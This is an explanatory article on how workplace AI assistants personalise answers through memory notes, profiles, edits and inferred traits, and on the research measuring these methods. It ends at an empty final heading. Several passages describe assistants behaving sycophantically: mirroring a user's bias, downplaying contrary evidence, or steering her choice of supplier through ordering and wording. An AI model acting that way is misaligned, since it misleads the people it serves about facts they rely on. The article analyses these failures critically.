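# Workplace AI assistants that adapt to individual employees: how they do it and what can go wrong

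## What does it mean for a workplace assistant to adapt to one person?

A workplace AI assistant is software, built on a language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for an employee. Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude are two examples. Personalisation means changing what the assistant does based on information about the person using it, such as her job, her projects, how she likes a report laid out, or what she wrote last month. Two colleagues who ask the same question can therefore get different answers.

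As of August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work a few times a week or more, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks adoption. The figure covers all AI, whether or not it remembers the user.

### The parts of the system

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Training sets billions of internal numbers, called the model's weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model itself retains nothing between requests. A conversation seems continuous because the surrounding software sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one.

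The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a model the company launched in February 2026 had a test version of a one-million-token window, enough for several long novels. Conversations can still outgrow the window, and since November 2025 Claude has summarised earlier messages when a chat nears the limit.

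A memory system is software that extracts notes from past conversations, stores them, and retrieves some for later requests. In Anthropic's version for software developers, the notes are files outside the context window, and Claude checks their folder before it starts a task. A user profile is a stored description of one person (role, traits, preferences, beliefs) that the software gives to the model with a request.

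Most personalisation works by adding text to what the employee types, so the model receives a much longer message. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, say this text usually includes saved memories, the user's standing instructions, conversation history, project material and retrieved files. They add that many systems do not retrain the model on the individual user. Microsoft also describes Copilot's saved memories as part of the context Copilot uses to generate a response.

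A company can therefore run one model for ten thousand employees and still give each of them different answers. A mistake in an employee's profile is also much easier to locate than one spread across billions of weights would be, because the profile is text that somebody can in principle read and correct.

Some assistants, called agents, not only answer questions but also plan steps and use tools themselves, for instance to search files or send emails. Microsoft (2026) divides Copilot roughly along this line. Chat answers questions and writes first drafts, though it can also take some actions, while Cowork handles complex, multi-step tasks. Autopilot, which Microsoft scheduled for early-access customers in November 2026, is an always-on agent with its own account and mailbox. An employee who delegates work to an agent mostly sees the finished product, so if personalisation changed a search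 along the way, she may have no reason to check that step.

### Adapting to the employee or to the employer

Employers shape assistants as well. They choose the model, connect it to company documents and write instructions about house style or forbidden topics. A purchasing department might tell its assistant to list approved suppliers first. That is a deliberate choice that applies to everyone in the department. Personalisation means that information about one employee changes the result. A rough test is whether a colleague with the same permissions and company instructions would get the same answer to the same question.

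The separation can be part of the software. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store of notes that agents can read but not change, alongside stores for individual users that agents can read and write.

Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) makes a different distinction, between memory and context. Memory covers the person, including how she works, how she communicates and what she prefers. Context covers the task, including its goals, documents, participants and constraints. When she prepares a presentation, memory supplies the tone and formatting, and context supplies the latest project updates and decisions. The distinction is useful, but some facts belong to both categories. For example, an employee's six years of buying from a certain supplier are relevant to both her and the task. Context can also be quite personal.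 Microsoft says that Work IQ, the layer of Copilot that handles both memory and context, learns what skills people have, whom they work with and how often.

The difference between adapting to an employer and adapting to an employee matters most for responsibility. If a firm instructs its assistant to favour suppliers that already hold a contract, that is a policy someone can defend or withdraw. Nobody has made such a decision when the assistant favours a supplier because one employee has praised that supplier.

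### What current products draw on

In July 2025 Microsoft added custom instructions and saved memories to Copilot. Employees use custom instructions to describe how they want Copilot to respond. Saved memories hold details such as a job role, a common task or a preference for Excel over PowerPoint. In March 2026 Microsoft added inferences from past chats.

The newest source of information is the employee's work content, beyond her conversations with the assistant. Microsoft's Copilot learns details about her, which Microsoft calls "work insights", from her emails, Teams chats and meeting transcripts. It can also look for patterns in the emails she has sent, such as tone, wording and structure, and use them to make its drafts sound like her. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reported the addition on 28 October 2026. It is available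 to users of the Premium version, where personalisation also draws on usage records and profile information such as the user's role. Users of the Basic version get personalisation without the work content.

All of this is on by default. Microsoft tells administrators that they need to act only if they want Copilot's memory off. It calls the material "private communication data" and says it uses the data only to personalise that employee's own tools and does not share them with other users. The work insights do not apply to Cowork, Code or Autopilot in the Copilot app, which are the parts of Copilot that act most independently. In November 2026, Microsoft announced that it was extending memory across Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and other programs, where Copilot can learn from how people create and refine their documents.

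Claude's memory draws on a narrower base, the employee's own conversations and tasks with Claude. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what it keeps: the user's role and projects, the people and places in their work and life, their communication preferences and working style, and their technical preferences and coding style. Since July 2026, Claude has written these notes as separate entries during a conversation instead of producing a daily summary, as it did before. If an employee mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude will use the new date in her next chat.

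Since August 2026, the same memory has also served Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes an employee who asks Cowork to draft an update for her manager. The memory already contains who the manager is and how the manager likes updates written. One person's profile can therefore include the preferences of someone else who may never have used the product.

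An employee with Microsoft's Copilot Premium has a profile unless somebody objects. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, Claude's memory stays off until an account owner makes it available and the employee then turns it on. Claude also leaves sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics out of its memory unless both the organisation and the user allow them. Both products let employees review and delete at least some of what the assistant has stored.

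### An analyst and three suppliers

Imagine a procurement analyst, who chooses and manages her company's suppliers. Over a year, she has repeatedly asked her assistant for short summaries in bullet points. She has also often praised supplier A, in chats with the assistant and in emails to colleagues, because its account manager answers quickly and a rushed order once arrived on time. Her profile now contains a note about the bullet points and another about supplier A. With a contract up for renewal, she asks the assistant to compare suppliers A, B and C.

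An employee's profile can affect the assistant's query, response and presentation. The query is what the assistant searches for, or what it asks the employee before it begins. The response is what it says or does, and the presentation is the order, length, format and tone.

Using bullet points is harmless as long as the facts stay the same, because only the presentation changes and the analyst knows best how she likes to read. Vendors tend to illustrate personalisation with adaptations of this sort. *Unlock the power of personalization* (Bothra, 2025), Microsoft's introduction to Copilot's memory, gives the examples of bullet points and concise replies. Microsoft's more recent examples are summaries at the top of a document, a date format and a preferred highlight colour.

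Now suppose the note about supplier A also tilts the comparison towards A. This can happen in the query, if the assistant looks up A's awards and B's complaints. Staiman and Zhou write in The Scholarly Kitchen that an agent can phrase its searches in the user's terms, rank supportive sources higher and blend mixed evidence into something agreeable. It can also happen in the response, if the assistant gives A's late deliveries half a line and C's a paragraph. Or the assistant can report the facts fully and fairly but list A first and describe it in warmer language. In each case the analyst doesn't get what she asked for. Her liking for A has no bearing on facts such as B's prices, and she wanted to find out which supplier suits the company best.

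Her praise for supplier A is evidence, since she has dealt with the firm and the assistant has not, and a sensible colleague preparing the same comparison would mention it. The problem is when her praise affects the assessment of all three firms without being mentioned in it. If the assistant writes "You have reported good service from A", she can weigh that and her manager can question it, but neither can do so if the assistant just scores A slightly higher without giving a reason.

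The two notes are hard to keep apart because both reach the model as sentences in the same message, and their form alone doesn't mark one as a matter of layout and the other as an opinion about the world. Staiman and Zhou want systems to separate presentation preferences (tone, length and format) from a user's beliefs and earlier conclusions, visibly enough for someone to check. Length is an awkward fit for the presentation category because a limit on the number of bullet points, unlike the use of bullet points itself, can leave out facts. If the analyst's summary has room for five points and A's missed deliveries would have been the sixth, her preference for brevity has changed what she knows about the suppliers.

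### How the comparison can go wrong

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user when the facts or the user's interests call for a different response. Suppose the analyst remarks that A is surely the most reliable of the three, and the assistant agrees even though the delivery records put C ahead. The same reply would have been correct if the records had put A ahead, so recognising sycophancy requires checking the records as well as the reply. In a less obvious form, which Staiman and Zhou call perspective mirroring, the assistant never says "you are right" but plays down whatever does not fit the user's view.

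A filter bubble is a lasting state in which personalised selection keeps a person from information outside their existing views and habits. A single lopsided comparison would not put the analyst in one, but months of searches and summaries that kept returning to A and similar firms could, if by the next renewal she still had not heard that B had opened a warehouse nearby. If she also read the trade press or talked to colleagues who use B, the assistant's selection would be narrow but she would not be in a bubble. A researcher would need a record of what reached her from every source over time to establish that she was in one.

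Steering is shifting a person's beliefs or choices through selection, order, wording or defaults, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, the assistant might list supplier A first, describe its price as "competitive" and B's as "cheap", and attach a draft order already addressed to A. Every statement may be true, so checking the comparison against the delivery records would not expose the steering. Showing the analyst the same facts with a different listing order, different adjectives and a different draft could reveal it, if she then chose another supplier. Steering does not have to follow what she already thinks, since the same methods could move her towards C, a firm she has never mentioned.

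## How does an assistant learn about an employee, and what does it then change?

The procurement analyst asked for bullet points in so many words, but she never told her assistant that she prefers supplier A. The software worked that out from remarks in her chats and emails. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, call a preference explicit when the user states it and implicit when the system infers it from behaviour or context. They also separate behavioural preferences, which concern how a person communicates and reasons, from topical preferences, which concern the subjects, facts and things she favours. Behavioural preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more with the situation. The two distinctions cross, as some examples from the analyst's year show:

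| | Behavioural | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "Use bullet points." | "Leave out suppliers that can't deliver within a week." |
| **Implicit** | She deletes the opening paragraph of every draft. | She praises supplier A in emails to colleagues. |

Explicit statements are more informative, but Xu and colleagues note that users make few of them, so developers also use implicit signals. An employee may write one standing instruction a year, while her ordinary work produces thousands of these signals. Implicit topical preferences are the riskiest of the four kinds because the system has to guess them, and a wrong guess can change the substance of an answer.

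### What counts as a signal

A rating, such as a thumbs-up, shows that an employee liked a response but not which part of it. A correction is more specific, and an edit to a draft is more specific still, since it shows exactly which words she changed, though not why.

An assistant can also learn from whether an employee accepts or ignores its suggestions. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that recovers reusable fragments from a person's earlier prompts and offers them again. The system records whether she accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each fragment. If she keeps rewriting a certain kind of preference, it saves her version and offers it first in similar contexts. If she often removes a fragment in a particular situation, the system ranks that fragment lower in similar ones. An ignored suggestion is the hardest response to interpret, because she may have disliked it, been in a hurry,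 or never scrolled down to it.

Microsoft's Copilot now draws on emails, team chats and meeting transcripts, which supply far more material than ratings do. However, what employees say in them is meant for other people. When the analyst thanks A's account manager warmly, she may be expressing a preference or just being polite to someone she will have to deal with again.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish historical data, which exist before a task begins, from interaction data, which the task produces. An assistant can learn what the analyst usually wants from historical data and what she wants now from interaction data. If she usually likes short summaries but writes "give me everything you have on C's late deliveries", the request should override her usual preference.

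### From a remark to a prompt

A memory system turns such signals into text for the model in four steps: extraction, storage, retrieval and insertion.

**Extraction.** A program, usually a language model itself, reads a conversation and writes short notes about it. If the analyst types, "A's account manager got back to me in ten minutes again, they're a joy to work with," the note might read "User prefers supplier A" or "In March, user praised the speed of A's replies." The first version turns a remark about service into a general preference, which is one way extraction introduces errors. The second keeps the date and the reason. According to Xu and colleagues, early systems often kept whole conversations, which were repetitive and made the useful parts hard to find. Newer ones summarise by topic, and many attach timestamps and topic labels.

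**Storage.** The system then compares the new note with those it already holds. Mem0, one of the memory systems in the survey, either adds the note, updates an existing one, deletes one, or does nothing. If the analyst complains in June that A has become slow, the system should revise the March note or at least place the complaint beside it. Some systems keep notes as plain text. Others organise them into trees, with summaries above and details below, or into graphs whose links record how facts relate and when they were true.

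**Retrieval.** A year of notes is too much to send with every request, so the system selects a few. It commonly does this by giving each note an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then computes an embedding for the new request and picks the notes closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. The request "Compare suppliers A, B and C" is close to any note that mentions supplier A. Because this closeness measures a shared subject, it can't show whether a note should affect the answer.

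**Insertion.** Finally, the software pastes the selected notes into the message that goes to the model. In the personalised-writing system of *Learning What to Keep* (2026), the model receives a block of rules learned about the user, five examples from her history and the current request. For the supplier comparison, the complete message might look like this:

> Company instructions: You assist the procurement department. Give prices in euros and rely on the attached records.
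>
> Notes about this user: She is a procurement analyst. She likes short summaries in bullet points. She prefers supplier A, which replies quickly and once delivered a rushed order on time.
>
> Retrieved documents: Quotations from A, B and C, and delivery records for the past twelve months
>
> Request: Compare suppliers A, B and C for the contract renewal.

The analyst typed only the last line. The message already contains a recommendation of A before the model starts its answer, but no note about B or C, because she has never had reason to mention them. If the note instead said that she had praised A's speed and had not yet dealt with B or C, the model would have the same evidence, but it would read much less like a recommendation.

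### Learning from comparisons

A system can also represent preferences as numbers. Suppose it shows a user two drafts, a and b, and records which she picks. A standard way to learn from such choices gives each draft a score for that user, r(a,u) and r(b,u), and predicts:

P(a preferred to b by user u) = σ(r(a,u) − r(b,u))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the two drafts have equal scores, the difference is 0 and the prediction is 50%. If a concise draft scores 1.2 higher than a long one for the analyst, the prediction is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction. To train the model, developers adjust the scores to make the choices users actually made as probable as possible.

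One employee makes too few choices for a system to learn her scores from those choices alone. Xu and colleagues describe a common solution, in which all users share a set of features and each user has her own weights for them. The system learns the features from everybody, so it needs only a few choices from each newcomer to estimate her weights. Suppose the features are brevity and detail, and the concise draft scores 0.6 higher than the long one on brevity and 0.4 lower on detail. If the analyst's weights are 2.5 for brevity and 0.75 for detail, the concise draft's total score is higher by 2.5 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.2, which gives the 77% above. For a colleague with weights of 0.5 and 2, the difference is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the predicted chance that he picks the concise draft is about 38%.

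The 77% is the assistant's estimate of how likely she is to pick the concise draft, and it doesn't measure which draft is more accurate. By that estimate, always giving her the concise draft would mean giving her the one she wouldn't have picked almost a quarter of the time.

A score also doesn't show why someone chose an answer. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave language models a chosen and a rejected answer and had them describe a person who would prefer each. Another model judged that 91% of the descriptions from the best open model tested fitted the intended answer, and this judge agreed with human raters 90% of the time. Many of the rejected answers suited people with less common but sensible needs, such as a reader who wants practical details where most want a short reply.

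These descriptions are plausible explanations of a choice, but they may not give the person's actual reason. Balepur and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what to eat and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". That person may be vegetarian, or may like enthusiasm or short answers. The models did worst at inferring why a study aid helped a student learn, and the researchers suggest that asking people for their reasons may be better in specialised fields.

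### Learning from edits

Employees edit drafts anyway, so collecting their edits gives them no extra work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm called CIPHER for turning these edits into written preferences. The language model's weights stay fixed. Gao and colleagues argue that retraining a model for every user would be expensive and might invalidate the safety testing it passed before release.

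Each time a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents (one or five, in the experiments) and the preference it inferred for each. If there are several preferences, the language model merges them into a single description, such as "concise, with bullet points". CIPHER adds a sentence to the prompt stating that the user has this preference, "which must be used when generating the response", and the model writes a draft. After the user edits the draft, CIPHER counts the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the draft into the edited version. If the count is low, it stores the preference it just used; if the count is high, it has the language model describe a preference that would explain the edits, and stores that.

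Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 rounds of writing emails. GPT-4, a language model, played the user, with preferences that depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. Without learning, the simulated user's edits to the summaries totalled about 48,300 tokens. The best version of CIPHER reduced this to about 33,000. On emails, the total fell from about 31,100 to 8,400, or 73%. When the researchers gave the assistant the true preferences, the totals were about 6,600 for summaries and 1,900 for emails, so there was still much to learn, especially on summaries.

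Two systems that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than a system that learned nothing. The two systems' totals were about 57,900 and 65,200 tokens. Applying a learned style to the wrong kind of document can create more work than using no learned style. For example, the analyst's terse notes to a teammate would be a poor guide for writing a letter that ends a contract.

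There is little evidence from people. Three people edited drafts to fit a preference that the researchers had given them, rather than their own taste. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of the drafts written with that preference known.

Later research has moved the idea closer to real use. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to retrain a model on edits logged by a working product, from one user or many, though its tests of personalisation still use simulated users. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) considers clinicians who correct AI-drafted medical records. It points out that Gao and colleagues did not base their simulated edits on how people really edit, and warns against treating every edit a clinician makes as a correct answer to learn from.

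The warning applies to offices too. The analyst may delete a line about B's low price because she thinks it is wrong, confidential or already known to her manager. If the system infers that she does not care about price, it will carry the mistake into the next comparison. Text she writes from scratch would be a cleaner sample of her style, but according to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), requiring it would probably make the product worse to use.

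### What a model infers without a profile

Even without a memory system, a language model can adapt to an employee by using clues in the current conversation. Her vocabulary, her subject and how she phrases her questions all suggest things about her, and training has linked such clues to different kinds of answers.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for these inferences inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then used the conversations to train probes, simple classifiers that predicted these traits from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the user's category 94% to 98% of the time.

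Next, the researchers changed the activations to see whether the model's answers would change. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and generated two answers to each question, one with the activations pushed towards one category and one with them pushed towards its opposite. GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct categories for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some of the changes went beyond tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

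Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard where users could see and change the readings, and tested it with 19 people. After six exchanges, the readings for age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Averaged over the whole conversation, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). In several cases, a reading that was wrong about the person still matched the model's behaviour. For example, the model kept suggesting dresses to a man who had given no information about his gender.

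High accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model computes a picture of its user. If someone mentions her grandchildren, for example, a classifier could estimate her age from the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that a simple predictor reaches from the input text. Garg applied this test to four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that some of their claims held while the input text largely explained others. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the model's activations, which altered its answers to the same question. This shows that the answers can depend on such internal signals, though the researchers' changes may be stronger than anything that arises in normal use.

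Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further by starting from natural conversations and the model's own conclusions. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, and treated the probabilities of the answers as the model's "belief", whether or not it was true. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first.

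The 128 numbers kept almost all the information about the user that probes could find in the full state. Altering them also changed the model's answers about the user more reliably than altering the full state. In Llama-3.1-8B, it moved the answer to the intended category 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the full state and 13% for a random change of the same size. But answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time on average. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income made the model recommend cheaper travel.

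Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on open declarations, where a user more or less announces an attribute, scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar declarations but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Their own probes scored about 0.7 on natural conversations. A test that relies on declarations therefore reveals little about what a model infers from an ordinary work chat. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces part of the inference process, from a user's fondness for the gym and heavy weights to the model's guess about gender. The paper describes its dataset as relatively contrived.

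These models are all open and fairly small because outside researchers cannot read the activations of the large commercial ones. Still, the results suggest that a profile page cannot show everything a model infers about an employee. If she deletes every saved note, the memory system can no longer insert those notes, but the model can form new inferences from her next few messages, and these never appear as notes she can read.

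### What the assistant changes

An assistant can start personalising a search before it retrieves any documents. Among the methods that Xu and colleagues survey, PBR generates text in the user's style and uses it to expand the search query. The analyst's search for "supplier comparison" could become "supplier comparison fast response rushed orders". PersonaRAG selects and ranks documents according to the user's behaviour during the session, so for the analyst, an article about A's customer service could move above an audit of delivery times. Persona-DB, also in the survey, fills gaps in a sparse profile with other users' information, so a new employee's results could reflect the habits of people the system considers similar.

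An agent can also change how it works with a person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, list 14 attributes of interaction with 31 possible settings, in four categories. An example from each:

| Category | Attribute | Possible settings |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and auditability | Sources | Cite them, or leave them out unless asked |
| Pace and flow | Clarifying questions | Ask all at once, or one at a time |
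| Strategy and initiative | Initiative | Act within the task unprompted, or wait for a go-ahead |
| Robustness and adaptability | Failed steps | Retry silently, or report the error and ask first |

To test whether models can pick up users' preferences, researchers had GPT-4.1 play users who each had one preference and had to show it through their behavior without stating it. A user who disliked interruptions, for example, might become impatient when the agent asked for confirmation. Four models carried out tasks with software tools, once with generic instructions and once with instructions to infer the user's preferences from a sample of their earlier interactions.

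The models then scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Agreement with the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on average, or 18.5%. The gain was 32% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 4% for Kimi K2. The average across seven measures of user experience rose by 7.6%, about a quarter of a point. One of the largest improvements was in whether the agent spoke up or acted at a suitable moment. The agents also completed the tasks slightly more accurately in most settings.

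Part of the gain may have come from the adaptive agents' instructions, which, unlike the generic version, told them to combine several tools in one turn and warned that unnecessary messages to the user would count against them. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same advice and vary only the history. The judges were also language models, but five volunteers' ratings of 20 of the interactions correlated with the models' scores at 0.52 to 0.78, depending on the measure.

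*Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Microsoft, provides direct evidence of the tone employees prefer. The researchers gave 327 information workers at a large technology company a chatbot with sliders for formality, personification (how human it sounds), empathy, sociability and humour, each running from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Each person tried the chatbot in seven applications, including coding, scheduling, customer service and wellbeing support, and chose the settings they liked.

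Most averages fell a little below the middle of the scale, but they varied a lot by task. People wanted far more empathy in wellbeing support (3.41) than in coding (2.14), and hardly any humour in customer service (1.77). One participant complained that too much empathy produced "obnoxiously long-winded and low-value answers". Job mattered less. Employees in technical roles wanted less personification than those in business roles (2.44 against 2.83), and somewhat less empathy, sociability and humour. Only the difference in personification remained statistically significant after accounting for the task and other characteristics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant differences by age or gender.

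These results suggest that an assistant should set its tone by the task first and by the person second. They don't support adjusting tone to a guess about someone's age or gender, although models can make such guesses. But twelve participants objected to empathy from a chatbot in every application, and a standing instruction would suit them better than a tone based on group averages. The chatbots in the study couldn't solve real problems, so the settings show only what people liked after trying them for a few minutes. The study didn't measure whether those settings helped people work better.

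### When a stored preference should have no effect

In *PrefIx*, the agents received a sample of relevant history, but a real memory system must find it among everything else. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), from the same group, tested this with four simulated users who gave feedback over 99 sessions and four months, and whose preferences sometimes changed. Systems that retrieve notes by searching for them did no better than having no memory. A system that keeps its notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but it also applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong.

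An assistant that remembers a preference must still decide when to use it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests this decision. Each item pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model must choose how to use the preference. "Ignore" means that it should have no effect, "Support" means that the answer should take it into account alongside general suggestions, and "Dominate" means that it should determine the answer. If the analyst asks which supplier had the fewest late deliveries last year, the assistant should choose Ignore for her preference for supplier A. If she asks for a shortlist of firms to invite to a meeting, Support is reasonable. If she asks the assistant to book a call with her usual contact, it should choose Dominate.

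The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate 8,255 items. They first produced an everyday request, then wrote preferences to fit each of the three labels. People checked more than 1,000 items and initially agreed on about 92% of them, which left a final test set of 953. The researchers also built harder versions with several preferences, only some of them relevant, and versions in which the preference was implied in an earlier conversation. In every test, they told the models to judge whether the stored preferences applied.

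| | One preference, all items | One preference, correct use is Ignore | Several preferences, every one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 86% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 6% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 12% | 2% |

Random guessing among the three uses would be right a third of the time, so three of the four models did worse than chance at ignoring a preference. GPT-4.1 recognised 96% of the cases in which a preference should dominate, so it evidently could use memory but mostly failed to ignore it when necessary. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

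Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the four models' scores don't establish a general trend. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, yet Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four, scored lowest.

When the models wrote full answers, the researchers sorted the mistakes into five types:

- **Filter bubble:** the answer contains only options that match the preference, although general ones would also have been useful. Because this concerns a single answer, preference narrowing is the more exact name.
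- **Redundant information:** the answer mixes general and preference-based suggestions when the user needed only one kind.
- **Under-personalisation:** the answer leaves out a preference that mattered.
- **Low feasibility:** the preference leads to impractical advice, such as strongly rhythmic music for someone who wants to fall asleep.
- **Verbose generation:** the answer repeats itself, for instance by restating the preference.

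The first two were common, and under-personalisation was rare. In the supplier comparison, the corresponding mistake would be an answer that discusses only firms resembling A. The analyst would have difficulty noticing it, because nothing in the answer would show that other firms had been left out.

Feng and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to attraction bias, a model's tendency to reuse and amplify words and styles already in its input as it writes. In their example, a user asks for a present for a cat while the memory holds an unrelated preference for lively reunions. The words "reunion" and "lively" become more probable as the model writes, and the suggestions drift towards a party. On this account, a note affects the answer just by being in the input, even when the model has instructions to check whether the note applies. *OP-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, examined attention,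 the mechanism by which a model weights the different parts of its input. The models it tested gave considerably more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after a correction for length. Attention weights are only a rough indication of what causes an answer, but this result is consistent with Feng and colleagues' explanation.

If the presence of a note causes the problem, reminding the model to judge the note's relevance may not help. On a set of failures from a large commercial assistant, models handled every preference correctly in 48% of cases with no special instructions, but in only 13% with a reminder to judge relevance.

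Feng and colleagues propose RP-Reasoner, which makes the model decide what the user means before it answers. The model lists several possible intentions, some involving the stored preference and some not. It ranks them by how naturally a person with each intention would have phrased the request this way, and again by how plausible each intention is given what the memory contains, then chooses the one with the best combined rank. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so, so a plain request for help sleeping counts against using the preference. On the commercial failures, this raised the share of fully correct cases to 73%, and the researchers say it resolved about 80% of the bad cases. Because all these cases had already gone wrong, the figures can't show how often the method would spoil a good answer. On RPEval's own items with several preferences, it reached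 24%, compared with 7% for the best simpler method in the same comparison, but this is still far below what people manage.

*PairPref* (2026) also examines how an available preference should influence the answer in the current situation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) relies on users' judgments instead of rules. It asks people which they prefer among responses that use the same memory in different ways, then trains a scoring model on their choices. The scores indicate whether and how a memory should shape a response. Such a model can capture distinctions that no rule covers, but it learns which uses of memory people like, and an analyst who is fond of supplier A may well prefer a comparison that favours it.

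## Why can an employee's choices mislead the assistant about what the employee wants?

When an assistant learns from the drafts an employee accepts, it treats each acceptance as a sign that the draft suited her. But she may have accepted it because it was at the top of the screen, or because she never read the alternative. Presentation bias is the distortion that occurs when people choose something because of where or how a system showed it rather than how well it suits them.

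### What people click on in search results

Search engine researchers worked on this problem long before chat assistants existed, because clicks are easy to collect but are an ambiguous sign of which results people find useful. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of students answering ten questions with Google. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

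That could mean that Google usually puts the better result first. In a second round, the researchers swapped the top two results for some students, and judges decided which results looked more promising. None of the participants suspected that the order had been changed. On swapped pages where the judges preferred the second result, students clicked only on the first result 10 times and only on the second 7 times. Where the judges preferred the first, the counts were 15 and 1. The students could evidently tell good results from bad, but being first still gave a result a large advantage, which the researchers attribute to trust in the search engine. The experiment was small, with usable eye recordings from only five students who saw swapped results.

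When the researchers reversed the list for another group, students looked further down and clicked on lower results. The results they chose were also worse on average. A choice depends on the alternatives, so someone who picks the best of a poor set doesn't necessarily like what they picked.

An option's wording and appearance can also influence whether an employee chooses it. Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010), in *Beyond position bias*, found in experiments on Google's search engine that clicks were biased towards results with more attractive titles. Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018), in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*, also mention salience, which is how strongly an item stands out on the page. In an assistant, a draft that is already open might be more salient than one the employee has to click a small arrow to see.

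### Correcting for position

To correct for position, a system needs a model of how position affects choices. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four hypotheses by altering the rankings of a major search engine. One of the simplest models in the field is the position-based model, which Agarwal and colleagues use. In the terms of an assistant's user, it is:

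P(chosen) = P(examined at that position) × P(suits the user)

In the model, a person chooses an item if she examines it and it suits her, and the item's position affects only whether she examines it. Suppose the assistant offers the procurement analyst two drafts for each of 100 requests, always with style A first and style B second. She examines the first draft 90% of the time and the second 30%. She accepts A 45 times and B 18 times.

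| | Style A, shown first | Style B, shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that she examines it | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Times accepted | 45 | 18 |
| Weight of each acceptance | 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11 | 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33 |
| Weighted acceptances | 50 | 60 |
| Corrected rate | 0.50 | 0.60 |

She accepted A about 45 times and B only about 18 times. But she examined A about 90 times and B only about 30, so she accepted A 50% of the times she examined it and B 60%, and according to the model, B suits her better.

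The method in the table is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance that she examines an item in that position. Each acceptance counts as one divided by this chance, so an acceptance from a place where she seldom looks counts for more. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) proved in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that this gives the right answer on average if the model is correct and every suitable item has some chance of being examined.

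The method requires only an estimate of how often people examine each position, not a record of which drafts she examined. It doesn't treat a missing click as a sign that a result was irrelevant, an inference that Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues (2019) warn against in *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank*.

Collecting more of the same data would not help. After 10,000 requests at the same rates, the raw count would be 4,500 to 1,800, and the assistant would reach the wrong answer with higher confidence. In the 2016 simulations by Joachims and colleagues, five times as much data improved a ranking system given weighted clicks but had no effect on one given raw clicks.

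### What the correction requires

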